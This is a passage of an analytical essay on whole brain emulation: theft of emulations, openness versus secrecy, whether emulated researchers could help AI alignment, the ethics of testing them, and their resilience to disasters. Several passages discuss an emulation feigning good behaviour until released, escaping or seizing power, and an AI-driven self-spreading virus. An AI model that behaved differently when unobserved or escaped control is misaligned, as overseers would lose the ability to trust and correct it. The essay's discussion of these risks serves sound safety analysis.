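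A thief might prefer to steal a copy of the emulation rather than take over the computer. The owner would still have the original and might never notice. If the emulation were of a general, the thief could question it about war plans, restart it whenever it refused to answer, and try a different lie each time. He could do the same to an emulation of a conscientious engineer until he found a story that persuaded it to work for him. Choosing trustworthy people to emulate would give little protection against this, because trustworthy people can be deceived and the emulation would not remember the failed attempts.

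The size of the file might help defenders a little. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, the file would be 100 terabytes, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than nine days, during which someone might notice. But a connection a hundred times faster would take a little over two hours, and data centres need fast connections between their machines. An employee could also carry the file out on disks.

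Encryption would offer stronger protection. Engineers can build computers that keep data encrypted at every level, but Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that in practice they did not, because such systems are less convenient to work with. Companies often encrypted data on its way to a cloud server and then processed it unencrypted. An employer who wanted to adjust his emulations frequently would also be tempted to leave them unencrypted.

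Other kinds of AI are likely to affect this contest before any emulation exists. A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of a science-fiction project called Orion's Arm, suggests that a highly competent AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation. This is speculation, but it is more plausible than it was in 2014 because, by 2026, AI systems can find and exploit some software flaws without a person directing each step. Defenders can use similar systems to find and repair the same flaws. Attackers have an advantage against old software that nobody updates, while defenders have one when they can search a new program thoroughly before anyone else sees it. Successful attacks on today's computers therefore show that ordinary computers would be unsafe for emulations, but not that secure ones would be impossible to build.

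Large data centres have guards, specialist staff and fewer ways in, so they might be easier to defend than millions of home computers. But a single break-in would yield far more than breaking into a home computer, and the thief might be someone who works there.

### Why the case for openness depends on security

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open science and open-source software for emulation, because they see some reason to believe that people can keep the relevant computers secure. Suppose ten laboratories have equal computing power, and one finds the last piece of the program. If it keeps the discovery secret, it runs every emulation in the world until another laboratory catches up. If it publishes, each laboratory can run a tenth of them, so none can dominate the others. Outsiders can also check the program for errors, including ones that subtly alter a person's character.

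This works because each laboratory can use only the computers it owns. If computers are easy to steal, a gang that owns almost none can take the published program and steal the hardware to run it, and the balance between the ten laboratories no longer protects anyone. The danger may then depend more on the most reckless group able to run the program than on the average one, and every publication adds to the number of such groups. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

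If thieves can break into any computer, they can also steal unpublished software, so a laboratory that keeps its program secret would lose the benefits of openness and might delay them only briefly. But a laboratory can keep its program on machines with no outside connection, even though nobody can disconnect all the world's computers. Secrecy might therefore delay the theft even where general security had failed, though the laboratory would have a monopoly in the meantime and might use it to take power.

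Publishing results would probably also bring emulation sooner, when computing is more expensive and the overhang is smaller, which Eckersley and Sandberg would consider safer. But if hardware is already plentiful when the program is nearly finished, bringing emulation forward by a year removes very little of the overhang, and the risk of theft should matter more.

A laboratory could publish its scans of animals, its methods for checking a model against a living brain, and its tests for theft or tampering, while withholding the complete human program until it knew more about how well people could defend their computers. Waiting would keep the choice open, because the laboratory could not take the program back if it published first and defences then proved weak.

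## Whether emulations could make advanced AI safer

Some people want to build emulations despite these dangers because they expect AI not copied from a brain to be more dangerous. They hope emulated people could help with alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue goals that its makers or humanity would accept. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made an early version of this case at AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. The research institute where both had worked later released the recording (MIRI 2014). In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

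The argument needs five premises:

1. The emulation is a faithful copy of a person.
2. It therefore starts with that person's motives.
3. It keeps those motives when people copy it, speed it up or edit it.
4. Those motives are good enough for a mind with great power.
5. It can do something about advanced AI that ordinary people cannot.

Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and treated them as independent, would be only about 33 per cent sure that all five were true. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a paper on what neuroscience could do for alignment, answers that emulations need only be safer than the other paths to AGI. This reply is fair if emulations replace a more dangerous AI, but weaker if somebody builds that AI anyway.

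### Whether a copy would keep its original's character

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo posted on LessWrong, argues that character may be one of the hardest things to copy. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how a person thinks. Yet patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This suggests, according to the memo, that moment-to-moment thinking is fairly robust, while the brain's update rules are sensitive to small chemical differences. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably talk sensibly, but it might resemble the original after years on a drug, or could even be "effectively drunk or insane".

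Short tests could easily miss such an error. Suppose a woman gains one unit of resentment a day and loses 1 per cent of her total each day. Her emulation is identical except that it loses only 0.5 per cent. After a week it is about 1.5 per cent more resentful than she would be, which nobody would notice. After three years it is twice as resentful. Real emotions are not this simple, but the example shows how a copy could pass every test in its first week and still become a different person. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, watching it for ten years of its own time would take two calendar years.

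The same evidence is also somewhat reassuring, because millions of people take antidepressants and remain honest, and people with either version of the enzyme can be kind. An emulation could differ from its original and still be a decent person, as long as the errors left it within the normal human range. The memo's more worrying suggestion is that wrong update rules might push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach. Experiments on emulated mice might catch gross failures of this kind, but they would reveal little about whether a human emulation would keep its promises.

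### Whether it would care about anybody else

A faithful copy should start with the original's motives. In the 2011 talk, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" and said that they have our values, while showing a picture of marching soldiers to make the point that our values have drawbacks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* lists aggression and power-seeking among the things an emulation might inherit, along with the ability to cooperate and to understand other minds.

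*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a more ambitious argument, which its author considers proof that a more capable mind can, in principle, be aligned with a less capable one. He expects that an emulation of himself would feel sentimental about him and would not scheme against him, even if it ran much faster. He thinks most people's emulations would care about their originals at least a little, and that such an emulation would protect its original if it came to rule the world.

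His main evidence is his own sense of how he would feel in a situation nobody has been in. He also accepts that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back its original's life. Even if he is right, his argument only covers how an emulation would treat its original. An emulation that adored its original could still be indifferent to everyone else, and preventing an existential catastrophe requires much more than keeping one man safe. He explicitly rejects alignment with "human values" in general and aims only to align one mind with another.

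*3. Uploading*, a post in a LessWrong series, disputes the common assumption that anyone with human values must be aligned with humanity. A burglar and a householder may be in conflict because they both value the same jewellery. Laws and police exist because people with ordinary human motives cannot always trust one another.

Even a generous person might change as an emulation. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an emulation may be less moral than its original because its environment and abilities would be so different. Suppose a man is honest partly because he would hate his friends to think badly of him. If his emulation runs a thousand times faster than they do, it will experience a wait of nearly 17 hours for a reply that takes a friend one minute to write. The emulation may soon care less about his friends' opinions than about those of its own copies. The Alignment Forum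 essay concedes that running an emulation ten thousand times faster than its surroundings might drive it insane, and that an emulation would become less like the original person unless it kept studying her.

Developers could slow the emulations down and give them company. They could also restore them often from a saved state, as Shulman suggested for superorganisms, though the emulations would then forget most of what they had learned. These measures make the third premise more plausible for a supervised emulation doing a limited job than for one that has escaped or taken power.

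### Choosing whom to copy

If character carries over, the choice of person matters a great deal. The 2018 review describes Eth's proposal to emulate particularly moral people. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) also argues for choosing the first person very carefully, partly on the grounds that an emulation would have perfect memory and become superintelligent. However, a faithful copy would forget things as the original person did, so giving it perfect memory would mean altering it. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Shulman writes that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population.

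These qualities can conflict. A humane official in a cruel government might have to betray it, and the government would probably prefer to copy a colleague who wouldn't. Even a careful and well-meaning committee would have to judge candidates by how they had behaved when other people could stop them, because nobody has yet had a million copies and no serious rivals. A commenter on the Alignment Forum essay worries that power corrupts, and that people with the resources of whole stars might do terrible things with them. He also asks why the first people to upload would upload everyone else once they had gained power.

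Wong (2024), in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, is far more confident. Writing for Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes the technology, he says it is almost 100 per cent certain that an emulation will not take over or destroy the world. He argues that anger fades and people get bored, so nobody would spend centuries plotting against humanity. He adds that a hundred clones of someone who doesn't understand nuclear physics would not understand it either, and that an emulation that bought enormous amounts of hardware and electricity would be easy to notice.

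A villain's emulation could overcome boredom by restarting from a moment when it was still angry. Its clones could each study a different part of nuclear physics. High power use would reveal a lone criminal, but not a government running emulations in its own data centres. Wong's point about motivation also weakens the case that emulations could make AI safer. If boredom would stop a villain from plotting for a thousand years, it would probably stop an emulated researcher from working on alignment for that long.

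### Whether people would understand emulations better than AI

80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might be easier to interpret than other human-level AI because we have so much experience with human intelligence. A manager can often tell when an employee is exhausted, jealous or hiding a mistake, and she might recognise the same signs in an emulation. Salamon adds that existing psychology could help people choose candidates and design institutions in advance, with incentives that reward good behaviour.

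The LessWrong memo takes the opposite view. It argues that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a large language model than inside a brain, and that by the time anybody could run an emulation, they would have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. An emulation's owners could record every simulated neuron, which would narrow the gap in what researchers can see, but they would still have to work out what the activity meant, which neuroscientists can rarely do today.

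The two sides are comparing different skills, predicting people from everyday experience and interpreting an AI's internal states. Everyday experience helps us predict familiar people in familiar situations, though people are still often deceived by those they know. It would help least with an emulation that was slightly damaged, a thousand times faster than we are, or trying to hide something. Access to an AI's internal states is useful only as far as researchers can interpret them. Emulations therefore seem to have a real advantage in predictability if they are kept close to ordinary life, but that advantage is doubtful for an emulation powerful enough to control a superintelligent AI.

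Testing could make up for some of this ignorance. Suppose an emulation would betray its employer in one situation out of every thousand. The employer could put it through 3,000 different situations, restoring it to the same state before each one, and would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one betrayal. Nobody can test a human job applicant like this, because she would remember the earlier tests. But developers can also restart an AI thousands of times, so testing makes emulations more trustworthy than human employees but not than AI.

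### Copies of trusted researchers

The most common proposal is to make many copies of people who understand alignment and run them quickly. Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes how this could help in a race where one competitor is four years ahead of the next, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the leader develops emulations first and can run them a thousand times faster than people, its emulated researchers get four thousand years to design safety measures before the next competitor catches up.

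The calculation depends heavily on speed. The LessWrong memo estimates that early emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, so a four-year lead would give each one at most about 20 years of working time. If the leader could afford 20 emulations, they would do up to about 400 person-years of work, as much as 100 extra human researchers would do in the same four years. That might be very useful, but a rich company could hire 100 researchers instead.

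Speed would also help less with experiments. Emulations running a thousand times faster than people would wait 83 years of their own time for a computer to finish a month of training an AI. Salamon considers this an advantage. She repeats a joke by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because faster computers let people succeed with less understanding. Emulations would speed up along with computers, so computers would never get faster from their point of view, though they would for everyone else. The emulations would have plenty of time to think between experiments, which should favour theory over brute force. This helps if thinking can solve alignment. But if researchers mostly learn by training AI systems and seeing what goes wrong, the emulations would spend most of their four thousand years waiting.

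Fast emulations might be more useful as supervisors. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would have nearly 17 minutes to consider each second of an AI's activity, and many copies could watch the same system. Salamon's abstract gives this as a reason emulations could make later, less human AI safer. The memo argues, however, that biological people with AI tools could do most of this more cheaply, and that the hardware for one emulation could run hundreds or thousands of copies of an AI. If so, emulated supervisors would be worth having only where biological people were too slow and people trusted a human mind more than any AI tool.

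A thousand copies of one researcher would also share her blind spots. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that alignment is too hard for one person or a small group to solve in isolation. Even a large group of copies could resemble one isolated person, especially if the copies ran too fast to talk to anyone outside the group. Emulating several people who disagreed with one another would help. The essay also says safety researchers who worked publicly on early forms of AGI have sped up AI capabilities without solving alignment. Emulated researchers might repeat this much faster. Salamon herself says that if humans can design AGI, emulations can design it sooner.

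She is also hopeful because emulations might be more cautious than we are. They could live indefinitely, so they would have more to lose, and after living through one radical technological change they might take the next more seriously. This could well be true of emulations that expected to survive, but it would not apply to copies whose owners planned to delete them after an hour.

### Improving a person into a superintelligence

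A second proposal is to emulate one good person and make the emulation more intelligent in small steps until it becomes a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. Nobody would then have to put human values into an alien machine, because the superintelligence would have begun as a human.

Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, they "can become inhuman fast". The memo similarly argues that since drugs can alter someone's personality through a slight chemical change, making a person much more intelligent would be a far bigger intervention. Its effects might be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose design the developers controlled.

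Developers could improve an emulation gradually and ask each version to check the next. If a new version seemed cruel or confused, they could restore the old one. But a wiser person should sometimes change her mind, which makes the check harder. Suppose that, after an edit meant to improve her, the emulation decides that most human institutions are indefensible and that she should replace them. She may have understood something that others have missed, or the edit may have damaged her judgement. Her previous version may be unable to follow her argument well enough to tell which.

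Even without any damage, there may be no single answer to what she would want after enough thought. According to the Alignment Forum essay, a person's values probably don't always settle in one place, and where they settle depends on her surroundings. Two careful teams could therefore start with the same woman and produce superintelligences that disagreed about what the world's future should be.

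The memo's other objection is that anyone following this plan would have to improve an emulation slowly while everybody else refrained from improving ordinary AI, which would be cheaper and easier to upgrade. According to the memo, this is unlikely without a worldwide halt to AI development. The plan therefore requires extensive political cooperation as well as a successful copy, and a world capable of that cooperation might have time to find a safer method.

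### Studying an emulation to learn what people value

Researchers could instead study an emulation, without giving the emulation any power, to learn what an AI should care about. For example, they could ask it whether a hospital should treat a young patient before an old one and record its whole brain as it decided. They could then restore it to its state before the question and ask again with one detail changed. The emulation would answer with no memory of the first version, which no living person could do. Researchers would need only a few emulations running at ordinary speed, so this avoids most of the doubts about power and copying.

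Studying an emulation to learn about human values would still depend on how faithful the copy is. The memo also argues that it would add little, because language models have already learned a great deal about human morality from our writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. One emulation might not be representative of people in general. Brain research might also explain how people form values long before anybody completes an emulation. The most valuable experiment would be to see what a person came to believe after centuries of reflection, but an imperfect copy is least likely to get that behaviour right.

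Neuroscience could help make AI safer without copying anyone's brain. According to the 2018 review, Sarma and Hay argue that human values rest largely on neural circuits that all mammals share. They suggest that an AI could start with those values as a first guess and learn the details by watching people.

The Alignment Forum essay suggests a possible reply, which is that an emulation is unavoidable. According to the essay, an AI that learned a woman's preferences well enough to act for her in every situation would probably end up containing a full emulation of her. But the essay acknowledges that the AI would not need to know how she bends her wrist when she flosses. The AI might be able to leave out much more, and nobody has shown how much it would have to keep.

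A complete description of what people value would not make an AI care about it, just as a con man may understand his victims' values perfectly without caring about them. Researchers who got such a description from an emulation would still have to find a way to give an AI those values.

### Whether making emulations safe would mean mistreating them

Several of the precautions above would be appalling if used on a biological person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with the story of Emma, an emulation built in 2080 by a fictional company called OpenMind. She starts as an average of thousands of volunteers' brains and is barely coherent. She needs several million years of processing to reach a state like dreaming or psychosis, and about another million before she can think clearly. To find out whether she is safe, the company tricks her into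 believing she has escaped and gives her what look like opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also makes her feel fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it.

Bradley and Saad count ten ways this plausibly wrongs her. The company creates her for its own purposes and destroys many of her copies. It makes her suffer, lies to her, brainwashes her and watches her constantly. It confines her, limits her abilities, works her without fair pay and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. They add that an emulation with such a strange history might suffer in ways no human can imagine.

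OpenMind could stop some of this without making Emma more dangerous. For instance, it could pay her, or store old copies instead of deleting them, although Bradley and Saad point out that saving copies means creating more of them. Deception is much harder to give up. If Emma knows she is in a test, she can behave well until the company releases her and then do as she likes. The 3,000 tests in the earlier example work only if the emulation believes each situation is real. If each test lasted an hour, the emulation would be deceived for a total of 125 days.

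Bradley and Saad argue that consent would not solve the problem, because Emma cannot consent to the process that creates her, and her consent could not be informed if the company has to deceive her. An emulation of a single volunteer would be in a better position. The volunteer could agree before the scan to tests that her copy would not recognise, as people do in some psychology experiments, and the copy would remember agreeing. But participants in an experiment can leave. If the copy changed her mind, the company could restore her to a point before she objected, and she would no longer object or remember having done so. It is also unclear why the volunteer's promise should bind the copy if they are different people.

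The company could also say that it isn't sure Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 per cent chance that she has interests comparable to a human's. Her main round of testing takes about 10 million years of her own time. At 1 per cent, that is equivalent to mistreating somebody who certainly matters for 100,000 years, or about 1,250 lifetimes of 80 years. The total would be smaller if most of the years were pleasant, and far larger if the company tested many copies, as it does later in the story.

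The strongest defence of mistreating Emma is that the alternative is worse. Many people would accept mistreating her if it were the only way to prevent human extinction. Bradley and Saad urge scepticism, because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by saying that their own group would benefit. A company might also claim that a crueller rival would win if it slowed down, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. The defence also depends on all five premises. Emma would suffer even if she turned out not to be a faithful copy of anyone, or to be no use against dangerous AI, so the less likely emulations are to help, the harder it is to justify what the company does to her.

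Mistreatment could also make emulations more dangerous. An emulation that found out about the false escapes and erased memories would have good reason to distrust its makers, even if its original was a kind and patient person. Developers could erase its memory again to hide the evidence, but then they would have to keep the secret from every copy for as long as any of them ran.

Bradley and Saad leave open the possibility of aligning emulations ethically. They would like developers to wait until they have a plan for both alignment and ethical treatment, and they tentatively suggest legal protections for AI systems that may have interests, and taxes on uses that might wrong them. A law could require consent from the person scanned, forbid painful training and let an emulation refuse further tests. Developers who obeyed it would know less about how their emulations behave when they think nobody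 is watching, and would therefore have to give the emulations less power.

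## Whether emulations would protect against pandemics, war and natural disasters

Emulations might also help because they have no bodies. They cannot catch diseases, do not need food, and could live on a planet without air. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap mentions backup copies as a possible benefit to individuals, and a civilisation could in principle keep backups of everyone. If a plague killed all biological humans, emulations could carry on what people had started, assuming they are conscious and that living on as software counts as survival.

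Emulations would change the outcome only if a disaster killed all biological humans, or left the survivors unable to recover, without disabling the computers or anything they need to keep running.

### Who would repair the computers

An AI Impacts essay argues that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI, because people run the power plants and replace the parts that break. Graphics processors last about five to seven years, and each step in making new ones depends on a few firms in different parts of the world. Emulations would also run on hardware that wears out, and they would depend just as much on people to power, repair and replace it.

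If a plague left nobody to make processors, an emulated population whose processors were new and lasted six years each would run out after about six years. The emulations could stretch this to 600 years by taking turns, with 1 per cent of the processors running at a time, as long as the idle ones did not decay in storage. The power supply and cooling pumps would still need repairs throughout.

Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra edits, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Its robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to hold them. Emulations could survive with slightly less, since they would only need to replace what wore out. But Cotra writes in a later post that removing all humans would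 still stop output in every major sector of the economy. She calls the point at which machines can first produce anything unaided "adequacy". Emulations would be safe from the loss of humanity only once every sector they relied on had reached it. If humanity died out before then, the emulations would die too, perhaps a few years later.

In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra suspects that poor control software holds humanoid robots back more than poor bodies do. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and thinks a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be useless however clever it was. If Cotra is right, emulations would help a great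 deal, because an emulated electrician would already know how to use her hands. If Lee is right, her skill would still be limited by a clumsy robot body that kept breaking down.

Emulations might also preserve knowledge that would otherwise die with the people who hold it. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because so much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Emulations of those workers could keep it available, provided somebody had already scanned the right few thousand people.

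Emulations would be much worse than AI at surviving on salvaged hardware. Some people think an AI could survive with one remote-controlled robot, a few solar panels and chips scavenged from houses and data centres. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. An emulation that needed a cluster like Colossus could not run on the chips a robot found in a house. It would need more than 4,000 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each just to hold 100 terabytes of synapse data in fast memory.

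Self-sufficiency would also remove one of humanity's protections. Planned Obsolescence notes that if AIs killed everyone before they could support themselves, they would also destroy themselves. Emulations would have the same reason for restraint, but they would lose it once they could survive without people, which is also when they could outlive a plague.

### Plague, darkness and attack

A pandemic is the most favourable case because it leaves the machines intact. Even emulations that still needed people could be useful if some people survived. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of humans. A disease that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million, which might be enough, but they would be scattered and mostly untrained. Lee imagines an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces. An emulated engineer could direct a survivor in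 the same way to restart a water treatment plant. Emulations could also run essential services early in an outbreak so that more people could stay at home. However, anyone who engineered a pandemic to kill everyone would know that emulations existed, and could release malicious code along with the virus.

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Emulations would not starve, but solar panels would produce much less power, so they would need reactors, geothermal plants or a large store of fuel. Running an early emulation could also take far more power than growing food for a person. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If greenhouses under lamps turned 1 per cent of their electricity into food, 10 kilowatts would feed one person and 100 megawatts would feed 10,000. A single emulation that took up a large data centre might use 100 megawatts. Engineers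 would have to make such emulations thousands of times more efficient before they needed less power than people fed this way.

In a nuclear war, attacks would endanger emulations more than the nuclear winter that followed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Emulations that staffed an army would be at least as tempting a target, whereas no one would have reason to attack a remote farming village. An attacker could also destroy a handful of chip factories, leaving every surviving data centre without replacement chips. Emulations would have their best chance in a neutral country that produced its own chips, but no country today has a complete chip supply chain.

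An asteroid impact could darken the sky in the same way, but without an enemy choosing the targets. Self-sufficient emulations spread over several continents would probably survive all but the largest impacts if they had robots to rebuild what the impact destroyed and power that did not depend on sunlight. This would be real protection, but the risk is very small. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, apart from an extremely rare comet or asteroid impact, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century.

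Some natural events would be worse for emulations than for us. Planned Obsolescence includes geomagnetic storms, which can disable power grids, among the dangers a machine civilisation might have to prepare for. A storm that burned out transformers across a continent would cause terrible hardship, but people can live without electricity, whereas emulations without their own power supply would stop running. Their saved files might be unharmed, and they could resume if anyone was left to repair the grid.

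### Backups and space settlement

A backup protects an emulation against the loss of the computer it runs on, but not against the loss of industry. A vault under a mountain could preserve a million stored emulations through a nuclear war, but if no working computer or robot remained outside, they would stay there until the disks decayed. To serve as a refuge, the vault would need its own power, machines and means of repair.

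Settling space would put more distance between the copies. An emulation could live on Mars without air, food or water. Once a receiver was in place, the emulation could travel there as data, though sending the file at 100 megabits per second would take about three months. A pandemic or asteroid impact on Earth would not directly harm the settlement. But a settlement that imported its chips from Earth would outlast Earth's industry by only a few years, and making chips on Mars would be harder than making them in a world that already has mines, roads and factories.

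A commenter on *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, wants faster work on self-replicating robots in space so that something of our civilisation would survive. Such robots would provide most of this protection without emulations, and they could also build homes for biological people. Emulations would make settlement cheaper and probably earlier, but settlements would still be exposed to some threats from Earth, since the link used to send new emulated settlers could also carry malicious code.

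### Why many copies can all fail together

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* observes that having many sites greatly improves the odds that at least one survives, if the sites fail independently. If three sites each have a 0.1 chance of failing in a disaster, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables several systems at once. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a fault that hits all three sites, the chance of losing everything becomes

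0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times higher. Seven more sites would reduce it only to 2.0 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to 1.1 per cent, without any new sites.

Emulations would share many faults. Copies of one person would have the same weaknesses, and identical software would let one piece of malicious code infect every site. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on the stolen processors to work out how to infect more. An attack of this kind could adapt to sites that were not identical, although defenders will improve too. While emulations depended on biological humans for maintenance, one pandemic could also remove the staff from every site.

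Sites could reduce these dangers by using different chips and software, running different people, and keeping some copies disconnected. The greatest variety would come from having both emulations and biological humans, who are vulnerable to different threats. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a plague kills all biological humans and an independent 2 per cent chance that malicious code destroys all emulations, the chance of both happening would be 0.02 per cent.

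| Who exists | Chance that nobody survives |
|---|---|
| Biological humans only | 1% |
| Both, but emulations need humans | 1% |
| Both, and each can live without the other | 0.02% |
| Both, and each needs the other | About 3% |

Emulations that depend on humans add no protection against extinction in this example. If humans also come to depend on emulations, perhaps because emulations run the farms and power stations, the loss of either group kills the other, and everyone is in more danger than if emulations had never existed. People could avoid this by keeping enough skills and simple machinery to feed themselves, though competition would push them to give these up.

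### Risks of waiting and risks of change

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular situation, so it accumulates over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as a world with superintelligent AI, and generally does not grow if the move takes longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying a dangerous step lets other risks build up.

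Fast emulations could shorten the wait for technologies that make the world safer. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases carried a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, the total risk over 50 years would be about 4.9 per cent. If emulated scientists developed good protection in five years, it would be 0.5 per cent. This reduction of 4.4 percentage points would justify creating emulations only if the step risk of creating them were smaller. For natural hazards, with a risk of perhaps one in a million a year, the reduction would be about 0.005 percentage points, and almost any step risk would outweigh it.

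The size of the state risks is disputed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judges them low compared with the step risk from AI. The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, which is the idea that something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. We can detect about 10²² stars, but no such civilisation. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is probably not an AI that takes over and spreads, since we would expect to see some of these AIs. She concludes that we should worry more about dangers that come before AI, including unknown ones. A commenter replies that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to be the obstacle, which suggests that it is behind us. If it does lie ahead, emulation is also a doubtful remedy, because civilisations that saved themselves by uploading should often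 have become visible.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that technological stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists, and that total risk is typically lowest at some positive rate of technological growth. Growth brings protective technologies sooner and makes people richer, which makes them more willing to pay for safety. The second effect might be weak in an economy of emulations earning subsistence wages, where safety would depend on the priorities of whoever owned the hardware.

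Faster growth can still be dangerous. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that doing hazardous experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, unless the annual risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Ten experiments run one a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, carry a total risk of about 1 per cent. If the annual risk rose with the square of the rate, doing all ten in one year would carry a risk of 10 per cent. Emulations could easily concentrate experiments in this way, because researchers running at a thousand times human speed would start new work long before governments had reacted to the last result.

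New weapons are the clearest example. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if a century of progress took place in a decade. The last century's inventions included penicillin, but also the atomic bomb and biological weapons. States opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature 23 years after the first atomic explosion. At ten times the speed, they would have a little over two years to reach a similar agreement. Emulated diplomats could negotiate faster, and copies might help enforce the agreement, but legislatures of biological humans would still have to ratify it. Emulated biologists could design a new virus and its vaccine in the same week, but the vaccine would still have to be manufactured and given to billions of people.

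## Whether emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Emulation research could do harm even if nobody ever finishes an emulation, because AI developers could use its findings. Writing for The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom predicted that the research would probably contribute to neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, AI before it produced even a crude, distorted version of a human mind. He expected that crude version to come before anyone could copy a person's beliefs, desires and personality.

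Neuromorphic AI worried Bostrom because its makers could succeed by copying features of the brain without understanding what they had made. He wanted the people who built the first human-level AI to design it from first principles, so that they might prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent. He objected to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs on enormous computers, for the same reason.

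The kind of AI he preferred has not arrived. Today's most capable systems are neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, and their developers only partly understand what they have learned. A developer who switched from a language model to a brain-inspired design would be replacing one poorly understood system with another. The switch would be dangerous mainly if the new system could do something that existing AI does badly, such as learning on the job from a few examples, and nobody yet knew how to control it.

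### Why useful pieces would come before a whole person

The 2026 essay that doubts whether a small, isolated group could solve alignment is mainly a case against emulation research, which it considers harmful by default. Its author, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, is not very afraid of finished emulations, and thinks a faithful one would probably be worth the risk given the danger from AGI. The objection is to what researchers would discover on the way. The argument has four premises:

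1. Scientists will come to understand the brain piece by piece.
2. Some of the pieces would make AI much more capable, long before anyone could assemble a whole person.
3. AI developers would get hold of those pieces and use them.
4. More capable AI makes human extinction more likely.

If all four are true, the research does harm until it completely succeeds. The essay says that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad", and that a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

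Understanding of the brain should come in pieces because some parts are much harder to study than others. Researchers can reach the surface of the cortex more easily than the structures beneath it. A neuron fires within milliseconds, but the activity of its genes may change over hours. The essay contrasts this with an imaginary scanner that yields no data for the first 95 per cent of a project and then all of it at once, which would give AI developers nothing to use until the end. The gap of nearly four decades between the worm's connectome and the fly's suggests that real methods have improved gradually.

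The essay counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial brain emulation. A finished emulation must include whatever makes people capable, so researchers would have to work that out before they finish. They might work it out long before they could reproduce a person's kindness. The author thinks ability and goodness are separate enough that a project could easily get stuck with a model that learns well but is far from human.

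The net harm from this depends on the odds. Suppose a project has a 50 per cent chance of producing pieces that AI developers can use, and a 5 per cent chance of finishing an emulation. If the pieces add 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, the project adds half a point on average. A finished emulation would then have to cut the risk by 10 points to offset that. These numbers are invented, but someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone could accept them and still support the project.

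The author expects ordinary neuroscience to produce few such pieces soon, because it isn't aimed at reproducing intelligence. The case against projects that set out to emulate people is therefore much stronger than the case against studying the brain in general.

### Enlarging a mouse cortex

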